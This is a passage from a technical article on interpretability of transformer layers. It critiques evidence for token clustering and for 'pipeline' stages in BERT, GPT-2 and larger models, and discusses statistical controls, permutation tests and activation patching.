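*Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* tests the theory on four sizes of GPT-2, two of ALBERT and two of BERT, using nine prompts. Seven have between 300 and 512 tokens: a Wikipedia article on Charlotte Brontë, a letter from 1861, an academic text, part of the *Iliad* in English, a passage of Camus in French, Python code and mathematical LaTeX. The other two are a pair of unrelated sentences with about 23 tokens and a row of full stops. The paper also tests GPT-2 Large and ALBERT-base with random weights.

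The main measure is the share of token pairs whose cosine is above 0.9.

| Model | Weights | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Trained | Reaches 0.87 to 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | Trained | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large | Random | Levels off around 0.75 |
| ALBERT-base, 12 iterations | Trained | About 0 |
| ALBERT-base, well beyond 12 iterations | Trained | About 1 |
| ALBERT-base, from about the third iteration | Random | 1 |
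| ALBERT-xlarge, 48 iterations | Trained | Below 0.30 |

In both models with an untrained counterpart, the random weights pull the tokens together more tightly than the trained weights do. The post concludes that the architecture collapses tokens by default and that training counteracts this. The evidence is strong for ALBERT-base, since the trained model has almost no collapsed token pairs at its normal depth, while every pair in the untrained model has collapsed.

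The evidence is weaker for GPT-2. The trained GPT-2 Small has a higher share than the untrained GPT-2 Large, but without an untrained GPT-2 Small, we can't tell whether training lowered or raised the share. A claim about trained models in general would require comparing each one with untrained versions from several random initializations, because a single set of random weights may be unusual.

The measure also can't distinguish several clusters from one shared direction. If the tokens formed $k$ equal clusters at right angles, roughly $1/k$ of the pairs would be close. A share of 0.16 would correspond to about six clusters, but a share above 0.87 means nearly all the tokens point the same way. In GPT-2, a few outlier dimensions alone could produce this. Repeating the comparison on standardized states would show how much of the clustering in GPT-2 Small remains.

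The post also claims to refute a theorem that collapse is faster in higher dimensions, because ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048 coordinates, collapses more slowly than ALBERT-base, with 768. Geshkovski and colleagues describe the theorem as being about whether collapse occurs. It also assumes identity matrices, so a trained model can show that the result doesn't apply to that model but can't refute the theorem. The post attributes slower collapse to a value matrix whose largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, is smaller. This fits the order of the models, but they also differ in other ways.

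### Falling energy

In every trained model, for every prompt and $\beta$ tested, the interaction energy rises overall but falls at one or more layers. With identity matrices, attention only pulls tokens together, so a fall means that some tokens moved apart for a reason the theory doesn't include.

That does depart from the theory, but the test is easy to fail. A fall counts if it exceeds 0.1% of the energy. At $\beta = 1$, a drop of about 0.001 in the average cosine in a single layer is enough, and this could happen in any of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. The number and size of the falls would be more informative than whether there was one.

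A fall in energy isn't a sign of learning, because it also happens in untrained models. In untrained ALBERT, the energy rises at every layer for $\beta$ = 0.1 and 1, and falls appear only at high $\beta$ in long runs. In untrained GPT-2 Large, it falls on most prompts. Only ALBERT fits the statement in the post's introduction that energy generally rises steadily in models with random weights. The post gives a more careful explanation later, saying that GPT-2 has a different matrix at each layer and that even random matrices rotate the states in ways that can push tokens apart.

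The post presents the value matrix as the most likely cause and then attributes the separation of clusters in trained ALBERT to repulsion, but none of its experiments isolates that cause. The feed-forward block or the learned normalization weights could also push tokens apart. Computing the energy after attention and again after the feed-forward block would show which part of the layer lowers it.

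### A control that exposed an artefact

The same experiments tested whether tokens attend mostly to others in their own cluster. The method treats attention weights as links in a graph. It rescales the rows and columns of the attention matrix in turn until they all sum to 1, then averages the matrix with its transpose so that the links have no direction. The Fiedler value, an eigenvalue computed from this graph, is near 0 if the graph almost splits into separate pieces. A head with an average Fiedler value below 0.3 counts as "cluster-routing".

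All attention heads in trained GPT-2 met this criterion on every prompt. All heads in untrained GPT-2 Large met it too, with values of about 0.000, so the result alone is not evidence that training taught GPT-2 anything about language. In untrained ALBERT, the values were about 0.97, at the other extreme. The difference between the untrained models comes from the causal mask, which prevents tokens in GPT-2 from attending to later positions.

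Two tokens are enough to see why. The first can attend only to itself. Suppose the second divides its attention equally:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column sums to 1.5 and the second to 0.5. Dividing each column by its sum and then each row by its new sum reduces the second token's attention to the first from 0.5 to 0.25. Further rounds reduce it to 0.17, then 0.125, and eventually to 0. The same happens with any number of tokens. The first row has only one non-zero entry, which must be 1, so the rest of the first column has to be 0. That leaves only one non-zero entry in the second row, and so on down the matrix. The rescaling therefore reduces all attention between different tokens to 0, whatever the model has learned.

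The post's code tries to correct for the mask by subtracting the value that uniform causal attention would give. But that value is also about 0, so the difference stays below 0.3 and the head still counts as cluster-routing. The post withdraws its reading of GPT-2 until a better measure is available. One option is to compare the share of a token's attention that goes to earlier members of its cluster with the share of earlier tokens that belong to that cluster.

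The interpretation still holds for ALBERT because ALBERT has no causal mask. Some heads in the trained model have low Fiedler values, while none in the untrained model do. This is evidence that training produced the separation, but not that the separation affects the model's predictions.

### A theory that includes training

Geshkovski and colleagues fix the weights in advance. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) study what happens when training chooses some of them. They replace individual tokens with a distribution over the sphere (the "mean-field" formulation) and add a little random noise. Attention stays fixed and pulls tokens together, while training adjusts the feed-forward blocks to reduce a loss at the last layer, with a penalty on large weights.

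They find three phases. Attention first gathers the tokens into a cluster, where they stay through most of the depth. In the last layers, the feed-forward blocks can drive them out. If a feed-forward block spreads the tokens early on, attention pulls them back together before the last layer, and the change does little to reduce the loss. So it is more efficient to keep the early weights small and make the changes at the end.

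To state this precisely, the researchers define an energy with the opposite sign, plus a term for the noise, so that clustering lowers it. Let $\Delta(t)$ be how far the energy at depth $t$ is above its minimum, and $T$ the total depth. For the best possible weights in a deep enough model,

$$\Delta(t) \le C\left(e^{-at} + e^{-a(T-t)}\right)$$

With $C = 1$, $a = 0.2$ and $T = 80$, the bound is about 1 at both ends and 0.0007 in the middle. The tokens must therefore be tightly clustered in the middle layers. The bound allows them to leave the cluster at the end, but doesn't show that they do. A separate result shows that they do leave after one training step from a fully clustered start, if moving away would reduce the loss.

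The theorem also requires tokens that are already biased towards a cluster and a loss that can't vary too much. In simulations of 64 tokens on a circle, all 20 runs at the standard setting went through the three phases, and a deeper model had a longer middle phase. Isobe and colleagues say these results aren't measurements on pretrained Transformers.

The little evidence available from a real model is mixed. Ethayarajh's average cosine in GPT-2 rises in the last layer, the opposite of an escape, but outlier dimensions account for most of it. A fairer test would be to compute the energy at each layer without the outliers, in both a trained and an untrained model. Until then, the theory gives a reason why tokens might spread out in the last layers, and shows that a long middle phase can arise from the penalty on changing weights rather than from a stage of linguistic processing.

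### What each control rules out

A control removes one possible cause and leaves the others, so an analyst needs several.

| Control | What it preserves | What a difference from the control rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture and text | The architecture alone produces the pattern | Effects of the size of the trained weights |
| Shuffled cluster labels | Size of every cluster | The overlap is due to chance | Effects of the architecture |
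| Shuffled word order | Every token and its frequency | The choice of words alone produces the pattern | A general reaction to strange text |
| Matched frequency | Real sentences | Common and rare words account for the groups | Other differences between the groups, such as position |
| Shuffled layers | The set of recorded states | The order of the layers makes no difference | Nearly every explanation of interest |

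Random weights usually differ from trained ones in magnitude as well as content. The analyst can separate these two differences by shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix, which preserves their magnitudes but destroys what the model learned. Running random layers on the trained embeddings also helps, since some of the groups may already exist at layer 0.

Even if analysts shuffle the word order, they need to match words for frequency, as described earlier for nouns and grammatical words. Shuffling doesn't change how common each word is, so common and rare words can still separate.

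### Shuffling the words

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) shuffled text to varying degrees in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. They took 2,244 texts from a varied collection and kept the first 1,024 tokens of each. They cut a text into blocks of 256, 64, 16, 4 or 1 tokens and put the blocks in random order. Most phrases survive in blocks of 16, but shuffling single tokens preserves only which tokens appear and how often.

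At each layer, the researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension of the text's hidden states, which is the number of directions in which they vary locally. Density-peak clustering also uses this number. They estimated it from each token's distances to its second and fourth nearest neighbours. In Llama 3 8B, the dimension peaked in the early to middle layers for both intact and fully shuffled texts, and the peak was higher for the shuffled ones. In one text that they shuffled to every degree, the peak rose as the shuffled blocks got smaller. Three other models gave similar results.

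Shuffled text has the peak too, so its existence isn't evidence that those layers analyse sentences. The peak's height depends on word order, but this could be because of either grammar or predictability. Viswanathan and colleagues also find that the dimension is higher for texts whose next tokens are harder for the model to predict, and shuffled text is very hard to predict. Replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type would preserve the sentence structure and help separate the two explanations.

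Shuffling can raise or lower the measured dimension, depending on which tokens are compared. Earlier studies that compared the *last* tokens of many texts found a lower dimension after shuffling. Those studies measure how much texts differ from one another, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues measure the variation among tokens within a text. A shuffled text may have more varied tokens and still end in a state similar to that of other shuffled texts.

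### A permutation test for merges

Shuffling cluster labels gives the number of merges to expect by chance. Suppose layer 4 has four clusters, A, B, C and D, with five tokens each, and layer 5 has two clusters, P and Q, with ten tokens each. A and B each send four tokens to P and one to Q, while C and D each send four to Q and one to P. If two clusters count as merging when each sends at least half its tokens to the same later cluster, there are two merges, A with B and C with D.

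To test this, the analyst keeps the clusters at layer 4 and reassigns the 20 tokens to P and Q at random, ten to each. Of the 184,756 ways to do this, 132,756 (72%) also produce two merges. At least three of the five tokens in each cluster must go to the same destination, and with four clusters and only two destinations, some clusters must merge. The observed count is therefore no evidence that A and B belong together.

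A stricter definition makes the test more informative. If at least four of a cluster's five tokens must move to the same place, the observed number of merges is still two, but only 4,356 arrangements have two. The p-value, which is the share of arrangements with at least as many merges as observed, falls to 0.024. If all five tokens had moved together in every cluster, and the definition required it, only six arrangements would have as many merges, and the p-value would be 0.00003. Because the same clusters give a p-value of 0.72 under one definition and 0.024 under another, the analyst has to fix the definition in advance.

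With hundreds of tokens, a program draws random arrangements instead of listing them all. If $b$ of $m$ random arrangements have at least as many merges as the real one,

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. To test a whole model, one can shuffle the labels separately at every layer and compare the total number of merges with the real total. This requires only one test. Testing each of 12 steps between layers would give about a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck alone, if the tests were independent.

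The test treats tokens as interchangeable. They aren't if the text repeats words, so the analyst should keep only one occurrence of each word.

Even a very low p-value shows only that the clusters at one layer are related to those at the next. They would be related in an untrained model too, because its layers also only add updates to their input. To find out whether training matters, the analyst has to count merges in both models on the same texts. For example, the trained model might have fewer merges on each of eight texts. If neither model tended to have more merges, the chance of all eight differences going the same way would be 2/256, or about 0.008.

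### Why shuffling the layers proves little

Putting the layers in random order is a poor test of whether a trend with depth reflects learning, because the trend will almost always disappear. The model in the first table of this section has learned nothing and its attention is uniform, yet its cosines rise at every step, from 0 to 0.97. Only one of the 24 possible orders of four values does that. If the cosine rose steadily over the 13 states of a 12-layer model, a random order would match it about once in 6.2 billion attempts, so the p-value would be tiny.

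Shuffling tests whether the order of the layers makes any difference, and in a running sum it nearly always does. A better comparison keeps the order and the addition, using either an untrained model or a path with the same step lengths but random directions. The analyst can then check whether the trained model's trend is steeper or changes at a different layer.

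## Reading an order of patterns as a processing pipeline

A trend across layers can survive every control and still leave open how the model processes text. Many articles get from the trend to the processing by an argument that they rarely write out:

1. Tokens group by property X at early layers and by property Y at later ones.
2. The grouping at a layer reflects what the model computes there.
3. So the model computes X first and Y afterwards.

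Some go further and conclude that the model computes Y *from* X. Older language software worked this way. One program labelled each word's part of speech, a second used the labels to parse the sentence, and a third used the parse to work out who did what to whom.

The first premise is an observation, and its truth depends on the sample, the distance measure and the controls. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and a toy example with four words shows how that premise can fail. In this example, the first coordinate encodes the topic (animals or food) and the second encodes the word class (noun or verb).

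| Word | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (3, 6) |
| purr | (3, −1) | (3, −6) |
| bread | (−3, 1) | (−3, 6) |
| eat | (−3, −1) | (−3, −6) |

K-means with two clusters groups the words by topic at the early layer and by word class at the later one. But the sign of the second coordinate gives the word class at both layers, and the layers in between only multiply that coordinate by six. The grouping would also change if those layers instead kept the second coordinate the same and set the topic coordinate to zero, which would put "cat" at (0, 1) and "purr" at (0, −1). The model does not compute the word class at the later layer in either case.

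Even if each layer computes what its groups reflect, the order of the patterns doesn't establish a pipeline. The model may work on X and Y in parallel, with Y appearing later only because it takes longer. The study of boxes in CodeLlama found this kind of parallel processing where a sequence would have been the natural guess.

### The classical pipeline in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) gave the best-known pipeline reading in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They used probes instead of clusters, on eight labelling tasks. These include parts of speech, phrases, dependencies (which word depends on which), named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

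They kept BERT's weights fixed. For each task and each layer $\ell$, they trained a classifier on a weighted mixture of the states from layer 0 up to $\ell$. The gain from a layer is the improvement in score when the classifier may also use that layer:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}^{(\ell)} - \text{Score}^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

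Here are invented scores for two tasks in a model with four layers.

| Layers available | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0 to 1 | 80 | 60 |
| 0 to 2 | 86 | 68 |
| 0 to 3 | 88 | 74 |
| 0 to 4 | 88 | 78 |

Task A has gains of 20, 6, 2 and 0, so its expected layer is 38/28, or 1.36. Task B has gains of 10, 8, 6 and 4, so its expected layer is 60/28, or 2.14.

By this measure, parts of speech came first in BERT, followed by parsing, semantic roles and then coreference, much as in the old software. A probe at a late layer may detect what an early layer added. The measure handles this problem well because it counts only each layer's gain over what the earlier layers already offered the classifier. But it doesn't show whether the layer produced new information or put existing information into a form that the classifier can use more easily.

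Tenney and colleagues themselves note that single sentences don't always follow the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes' prediction for the semantic role of "toronto", the thing acted on, stabilizes by layer 2 or 3. Its entity label changes from a place to an organization only between layers 3 and 7, although entities come before roles on average. In a sentence that begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first label "today" as a common noun and a date. The part of speech changes to a proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changes to an organization in layers 4 to 5. Agent begins to appear as a possible role in layers 6 to 9. Tenney and colleagues describe such cases as the model revising low-level decisions in light of high-level information, which a strict pipeline can't do.

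An average order can hold even if many inputs reverse it. For example, the entity type might settle at layer 2 and the role at layer 6 in six sentences out of ten, while in the other four the type settles at layer 7 and the role at layer 5. The type then settles earlier on average, at layer 4.0 compared with 5.6 for the role, even though the role settles first in 40% of the sentences.

### What an expected layer measures

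In the invented table, layer 1 helps more than any other layer with both task A and task B. B counts as the later task because its gains are more spread out across the layers, which gives it a later expected layer.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) found the same thing in the published BERT results. Each of the eight tasks has its largest gain in one of the first four of 24 layers, and six have it in the first. The tasks' order in the classical pipeline correlates with their expected layer (0.93), but almost as strongly with how concentrated their gains are (−0.87). The data are therefore equally consistent with all layers adding surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

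Tenney and colleagues also summarized each task by its average layer, weighted by how much the classifier relies on each layer in its mixture. The correlation between these averages and the classical order is only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks.

Gains can also be negative, and Niu and colleagues found that drops are common and substantial in the published results. Scores that measured only the available information shouldn't drop, because each classifier can use everything the previous one could. Negative gains also make the formula hard to interpret. With gains of 10 at layer 1, 10 at layer 2 and −5 at layer 4, the expected layer is 10/15, or 0.67, which is before the first layer that helped.

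Niu and colleagues also reanalysed ten probing tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had run on BERT in 2019, and built their own probe, which learns for every sentence how much weight to give each layer and token. They trained it on the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded it over 30 rounds of training. They then used Kendall's τ to compare the order of the tasks' top layers with the order surface, syntax, semantics. Kendall's τ is 1 when the orders match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.50 for all ten tasks but only 0.13 without the two surface tasks (sentence length and which words occur). So surface information comes earlier, but syntax and semantics can't be told apart by layer.

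That second finding depends on which tasks count as semantic. The five semantic tasks include tense, subject number and object number, which one of the article's reviewers objected are arguably grammatical. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, the best layers are 6, 7 and 9 for the syntactic tasks and 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12 for the semantic ones, which gives a τ of 0.27. If the three disputed tasks move to the syntactic group, τ rises to 0.60. That leaves only two semantic tasks, too few to establish a pipeline. But the evidence against a pipeline is also inconclusive, because a defensible relabelling more than doubles the correlation.

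The variation between sentences doesn't depend on these labels. Niu and colleagues noted the layer with the highest weight for each test sentence. The standard deviation of that layer's number across sentences was at least 1 for six of the ten tasks and reached 2.4 for tense. The standard deviation also changed with the random seed. For the task of detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, it was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another. The best layer from a single run is therefore weak evidence. For tense, the choice of layer hardly matters, because accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differs by only 0.3 percentage points.

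### How far apart the words are

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, looked for a cause of the order other than the type of task. Coreference often connects words that are far apart, while a part of speech belongs to a single word. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will appear in later layers for that reason alone.

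They defined context length as the distance between the first and last tokens an example involves, and computed the expected layer separately for short and long examples. For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations between entities, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

They then showed that an order can reverse without any change to the model. At every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But when they used only dependencies of length 9 or more and entities of length 3 to 5, dependencies had the higher expected layer.

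| Task | Short examples | Long examples | Share of short examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 6 | 10% | 5.7 |
| Entities | 4 | 7 | 90% | 4.3 |

Dependencies are one layer earlier in both columns and 1.4 layers later on average.

Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders of their seven tasks by varying the mixture of context lengths for each task. Although that number has become the usual argument against the pipeline, it is only about 4% of the 5,040 possible orders, so some of the order in BERT is robust to context length. Some of the mixtures are also extreme, and ordinary text would produce fewer orders.

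A less artificial comparison gives two tasks the same mixture of lengths. With lengths matched, the difference between the tasks' expected layers shrank by 86% for one pair and grew more than fiftyfold for another. This control for probes is similar to matching word frequency for clusters. An analyst who sees grammatical groups at layer 3 and groups by reference at layer 8 can also match lengths to check whether the reference groups appear later merely because they depend on more distant words.

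### Phases in question answering

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, come closer to trajectory analysis, because they follow the tokens of a text through the layers and look at how they group. They fine-tuned BERT on three collections of questions, each with a passage containing the answer. SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia articles, HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several places, and bAbI consists of artificial puzzles.

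One SQuAD question asks for a common punishment in the UK and Ireland, and the answer is "detention". The researchers describe four phases:

- In the early layers, tokens group by topic, with school words in one cluster and country words in another.
- In the middle layers, "detention", "schools" and the names of the countries that use this punishment form a cluster.
- Later, the tokens of the question join those of the sentence that contains the answer.
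- In the last layers, most clusters dissolve and "detention" stands apart from the rest.

Much of this evidence is visual. Van Aken and colleagues tried three methods of reducing the states to two dimensions and kept PCA because it showed the most distinct clusters. They checked these clusters by running k-means on the full states, but at each layer they set the number of clusters to the number they saw in the plot. The check can therefore show that k-means groups the same tokens together, but not that the number of groups is right. The clusters they circle come from selected examples, and they don't report how many questions go through the four phases.

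Their probes are a better check. Classifiers trained on single layers could recognize named entities first, then coreference and relations in later layers, and finally the sentences relevant to the question. This order agrees with the pictures, but all the tasks overlap across layers, and the researchers say BERT can run several phases at once.

The first and last phases would be hard to avoid in any model that answers correctly. After two layers, the states are still close to the embeddings, which already place related words near one another. For SQuAD and HotpotQA, a linear layer on the final states scores each token as the start or end of the answer, so to answer correctly, the model has to separate the answer from the other tokens along some direction. These two phases therefore mostly reflect the form of the input and output. We can learn more about the model from the middle phases,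 because they could have turned out differently.

Results from GPT-2 hint that the fourth and last phase depends on the form of the output. The model learned to solve nearly all the bAbI puzzles. In the example that van Aken and colleagues plot, its last layer sets apart the question and the relevant sentence but leaves the answer, "cats", among the other words of its sentence. They read the plot as a sign that their findings extend to other transformers. The plot also suggests that a model can answer without the fourth phase.

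With a second method, the matching of question and passage appears at the opposite end of BERT. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) defined each layer's role using integrated gradients, which estimate how much each part of a layer's state contributes to the output. It found that the initial layers focus on the interaction between question and passage, and that later layers work on context and strengthen the answer.

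Both accounts could be right. The early layers may do the computation that matters for matching, and the states of the question and the relevant sentence may come together only later. The pattern would then appear several layers after the computation that caused it. The two studies may also define matching differently, since closeness is not the same as contribution to the output. In either case, the layer where two groups meet does not reliably show which layer connects them.

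Ramnath and colleagues also found that on "how many" questions, BERT's later layers focus on wrong numbers in the passage, yet the model still gives the right answer. Predictions of BERT's answer based on those layers would therefore often be wrong.

### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2

Later claims of stages concern next-token prediction in larger models rather than linguistic tasks. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (May 2026) reports three phases in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

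The method starts from the tuned lens. At each layer, a trained map changes the state $h$ to $(I + A)h + b$, so that applying the model's final readout to the result comes as close as possible to the model's actual prediction. The matrix $A$ is the correction to the state. The researchers find the directions on which $A$ acts most strongly, keep the top 5%, 10% or 15%, and compare the sets at neighbouring layers. The similarity is 1 if two sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity rises with depth, stays roughly level and then falls, and the researchers place one boundary where it rises and another where it falls.

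| Phase | Average share of depth | Interpretation in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 19.8% | Layers add several candidates for the next token, superposed on one another |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59.0% | Updates lift one candidate above the rest |
| Focal Convergence | 21.2% | Updates write the winner in a form that the final readout can use |

The boundaries should be treated with caution because the method always produces two. It divides the depth at its midpoint, draws a straight line between the ends of the curve in each half, and places a boundary about where the curve is furthest from the line. Applied to the smooth curve $1 - (2x-1)^4$, which has no real boundaries, the method places them at 18.5% and 81.5% of the depth, where $x$ runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. The three "phases" take up 18.5%, 63% and 18.5% of the depth, close to the published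 averages.

The article's checks don't exclude this. It shows that curves with a single peak fit the similarities well and that the boundaries hardly move when one keeps more or fewer directions. Both would also be true of a smooth curve. The share of positions at which the lens already ranks the final prediction first also rises continuously through all three phases. (The article gives this share at layer 1 as about 20% in one place and 28% to 33% in another.)

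The fall in similarity at the end may also come partly from the lens. A state near the last layer needs little correction, so $A$ may be small there, and training may not determine its main directions well. Neighbouring layers would then look different because of noise. The similarity measure doesn't depend on the size of $A$, so it can't be used to detect this problem. Training each layer's lens twice and comparing the two results would show how much noise there is.

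Other results are better evidence for the phases because they were not used to place the boundaries. The effective rank of the states rises through the first phase and peaks near its end. In the third phase, the updates become up to ten times as long and, in seven of the eight models, use fewer directions. The logit lens ranks the final prediction first at about 1% of positions in the first phase, 3% to 10% in the second and 30% to 50% in the third.

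In deeper models, the middle phase takes up nearly all the extra layers, while the first grows slowly and the last stays almost the same length. If the boundaries came only from one smooth curve stretched to each model's depth, all three phases would grow in proportion.

So there is fair evidence that the last few layers of these models differ from the ones before them. But the names imply more than was measured. For example, "hoisting" describes a contest between candidates, while the data show that a trained readout finds the final token more often in deeper layers. The article says that its interpretations rest on correlations and that interventions could provide stronger evidence for them.

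### Grammar first or meaning first

Tenney and colleagues report that BERT handles grammar before meaning. Smigaj's Concept Trajectory Analysis of GPT-2 reports the reverse, with words grouping by meaning in the early layers and by grammatical class later. Because the studies differ in almost everything, not only the model, these results don't establish that the two models work in opposite ways.

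| | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sentences | Single words |
| Measure | Gains in a classifier's score | Clusters |
| "Grammar" | Parts of speech and relations between words | Word classes |
| "Meaning" | Roles and reference in a sentence | What kind of thing a word names |
| What the last layer serves to predict | Hidden tokens of the text | The next token |

The two uses of "meaning" hardly overlap. The GPT-2 sample consists of single words, which have no semantic role and nothing earlier to refer to, so the kind of meaning that appears late in BERT can't occur there. The kind that appears early in GPT-2 is close to what a word's embedding contains before any layer has run.

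The order also depends a good deal on the method used to measure it. In BERT, van Aken and colleagues' clusters put topic first, whereas probes put parts of speech first. Their BERT was fine-tuned, but fine-tuning had little effect on probe results for entities, coreference and relations, so it is unlikely to have reversed the order. Clusters in the seven models that Sajjad and colleagues studied also moved from letter patterns to grammar in later layers. Grammar therefore tends to come late in both BERT and GPT-2 when the method is clustering.

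*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied the same probes to 25 models of both kinds. The probes predicted a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural, from the word's state in a sentence. Linear classifiers predicted the dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, and accuracy declined with depth. They predicted inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. This pattern appeared in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

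Inflection is only one part of grammar, and it's often visible in the word itself, as in the "-ed" of "walked". A classifier can therefore find it at layer 0, before the model has computed anything. Still, if GPT-2's states contain inflection at every layer, late clusters based on grammar don't show that the model works out grammar late. Likewise, the word class of the four words at the beginning of this section is readable throughout but determines the groups only at the end.

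The flat line for inflection also depends on the classifier. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, accuracy was between 65% and 90% and fell with depth. Someone using only random forests might have described inflection as an early feature that the model gradually discards.

GPT-2 is trained to predict the next token, and a word's class limits what can follow it, so there is reason to expect its last layer to group words by grammar. BERT is trained to fill in hidden tokens, so there is less reason to expect its last layer to group words by what comes next.

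So far, differences in the text and the measure explain most of the contrast, and a difference between the models may explain some of the rest. To isolate the difference between the models, an analyst would have to run the same sentences through both, follow the same words, and use one set of labels for both clusters and probes. Also running those words without their sentences would show what the sentences contribute.

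### Large features and similar shapes

Clusters can miss a feature that the model needs if that feature accounts for little of the variance, as Friedman and colleagues' bracket models showed. This could distort the apparent order of stages, because some features systematically account for more variance than others. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several features of the same inputs. Features that were simpler or learned earlier in training tended to account for more of the variance, even when the network had learned all of them equally well. In 2025, they showed that this bias can distort conclusions from PCA and from comparisons of distances. A network might compute a simple and a complex feature in the same layer, while clusters show only the simple one until a later layer amplifies the complex one. Processing would then appear to progress from simple to complex.

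In one group of Li and Subramani's models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the middle layers, possibly because of massive activations. Clustering the raw states would group them by their position along that direction. Yet a linear classifier can still predict inflection from the same layers with at least 90% accuracy.

Similar groups can also come from different mechanisms. Two models might both separate nouns from verbs at layer 4, one by working out each word's role in the sentence and the other by checking only whether the previous word is "the" or "to". If every noun in the sample follows "the" and every verb follows "to", the two models can have identical distances, clusters and paths. Sentences such as "they walk home" would tell them apart. Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated this problem with vision models and brain recordings, where confounds in the test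 images can give systems that work differently very similar patterns of distances.

Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence for a shared pipeline than it seems, at least when both were tested on the same texts. A second corpus helps only if the correlation doesn't hold in it. Another corpus in which nouns usually follow "the" would produce the same result.

### When stages are a useful summary

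Someone who defends stages doesn't have to defend the pipeline reading. "The last six layers turn the state into a prediction" may be a good summary of many measurements even if each layer does several things at once. Biologists divide an embryo's growth into stages without supposing that every cell changes on the same day. This defence is reasonable, provided that the summary predicts something that wasn't used to form the clusters or set the boundaries.

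The three-phase article offers such a prediction. Suppose the last phase of a 28-layer model has six layers. In a 56-layer model of the same family, that phase should also have six layers if its length is fixed, or twelve if it takes up a fixed share of the depth. An analyst can predict the boundary in a new model before measuring it, and the measurement could show that the claim is wrong. Pandey and colleagues set their boundaries by formula, so no model could contradict those boundaries.

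Van Aken and colleagues make another testable claim, which the examples in their article suggest but don't test. When BERT gives a wrong answer with high confidence, its tokens go through the usual phases but centre on the wrong answer. When its confidence is low, most tokens stay in one cluster or keep the topical clusters from the early layers. If so, a score for how clearly the phases appear should help to predict errors on new questions. To be useful, the score would have to predict errors better than the model's own confidence, which is easier to obtain.

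Agreement between methods is the other main defence, and it is more convincing when the methods can go wrong in different ways. Probes and clusters that use the same states and sentences share any confound in the text, such as context length. Agreement between descriptions is weaker evidence still, because it's easy to match a beginning, a middle and an end in words. The three-phase article, for example, compares its phases with three that Bruno and colleagues derived in a mathematical model of transformers, and finds that the first two correspond while the third differs. A stricter test would be to check whether two methods put a boundary at the same layer of the same model.

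The methods agree most clearly that information about which word is at a position is most accessible in the early layers. Jawahar and colleagues' tasks, Niu and colleagues' layer weights and Li and Subramani's classifiers all support this. An untrained transformer might well show the same pattern, because it also starts from the embedding and adds material from other positions at every layer. Researchers should therefore check whether accuracy for the dictionary form falls as fast with random weights before treating even this order as something the model has learned.

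## Testing a reading by changing the states

Testing the second premise of the pipeline reading, that the groups at a layer reflect what the model computes there, requires an experiment. Suppose the occurrences of "bank" separate by sense at layer 8 of a 24-layer model. If the model uses this separation, replacing the state of a money "bank" with that of a river "bank" at that layer should shift the continuation toward the river sense, and a random change of the same size should not. Researchers usually call this kind of replacement activation patching.

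### Exchanging two senses of "bank"

The two prompts should differ as little as possible, for example:

- After the loan, he went back to the bank and saw the
- After the swim, he went back to the bank and saw the

If "loan" and "swim" are single tokens, "bank" has the same position in both prompts. The analyst runs the river prompt and saves the state of "bank" after layer 8. The analyst then runs the money prompt, replaces the state of "bank" after layer 8 with the saved state, and lets the remaining 16 layers run as usual.

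The output measure $D$ is the model's score for "manager" minus its score for "water" at the end of the prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, prefer a difference of this kind to counting changed predictions. Several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so changing one of them may matter without changing the top word. To compare prompts, the analyst can express the effect as a share of the distance between the two original outputs:

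$$s = \frac{D_{\text{money}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{money}} - D_{\text{river}}}$$

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Run | $D$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Money prompt, unchanged | 3.0 | 0 |
| River prompt, unchanged | −2.0 | 1 |
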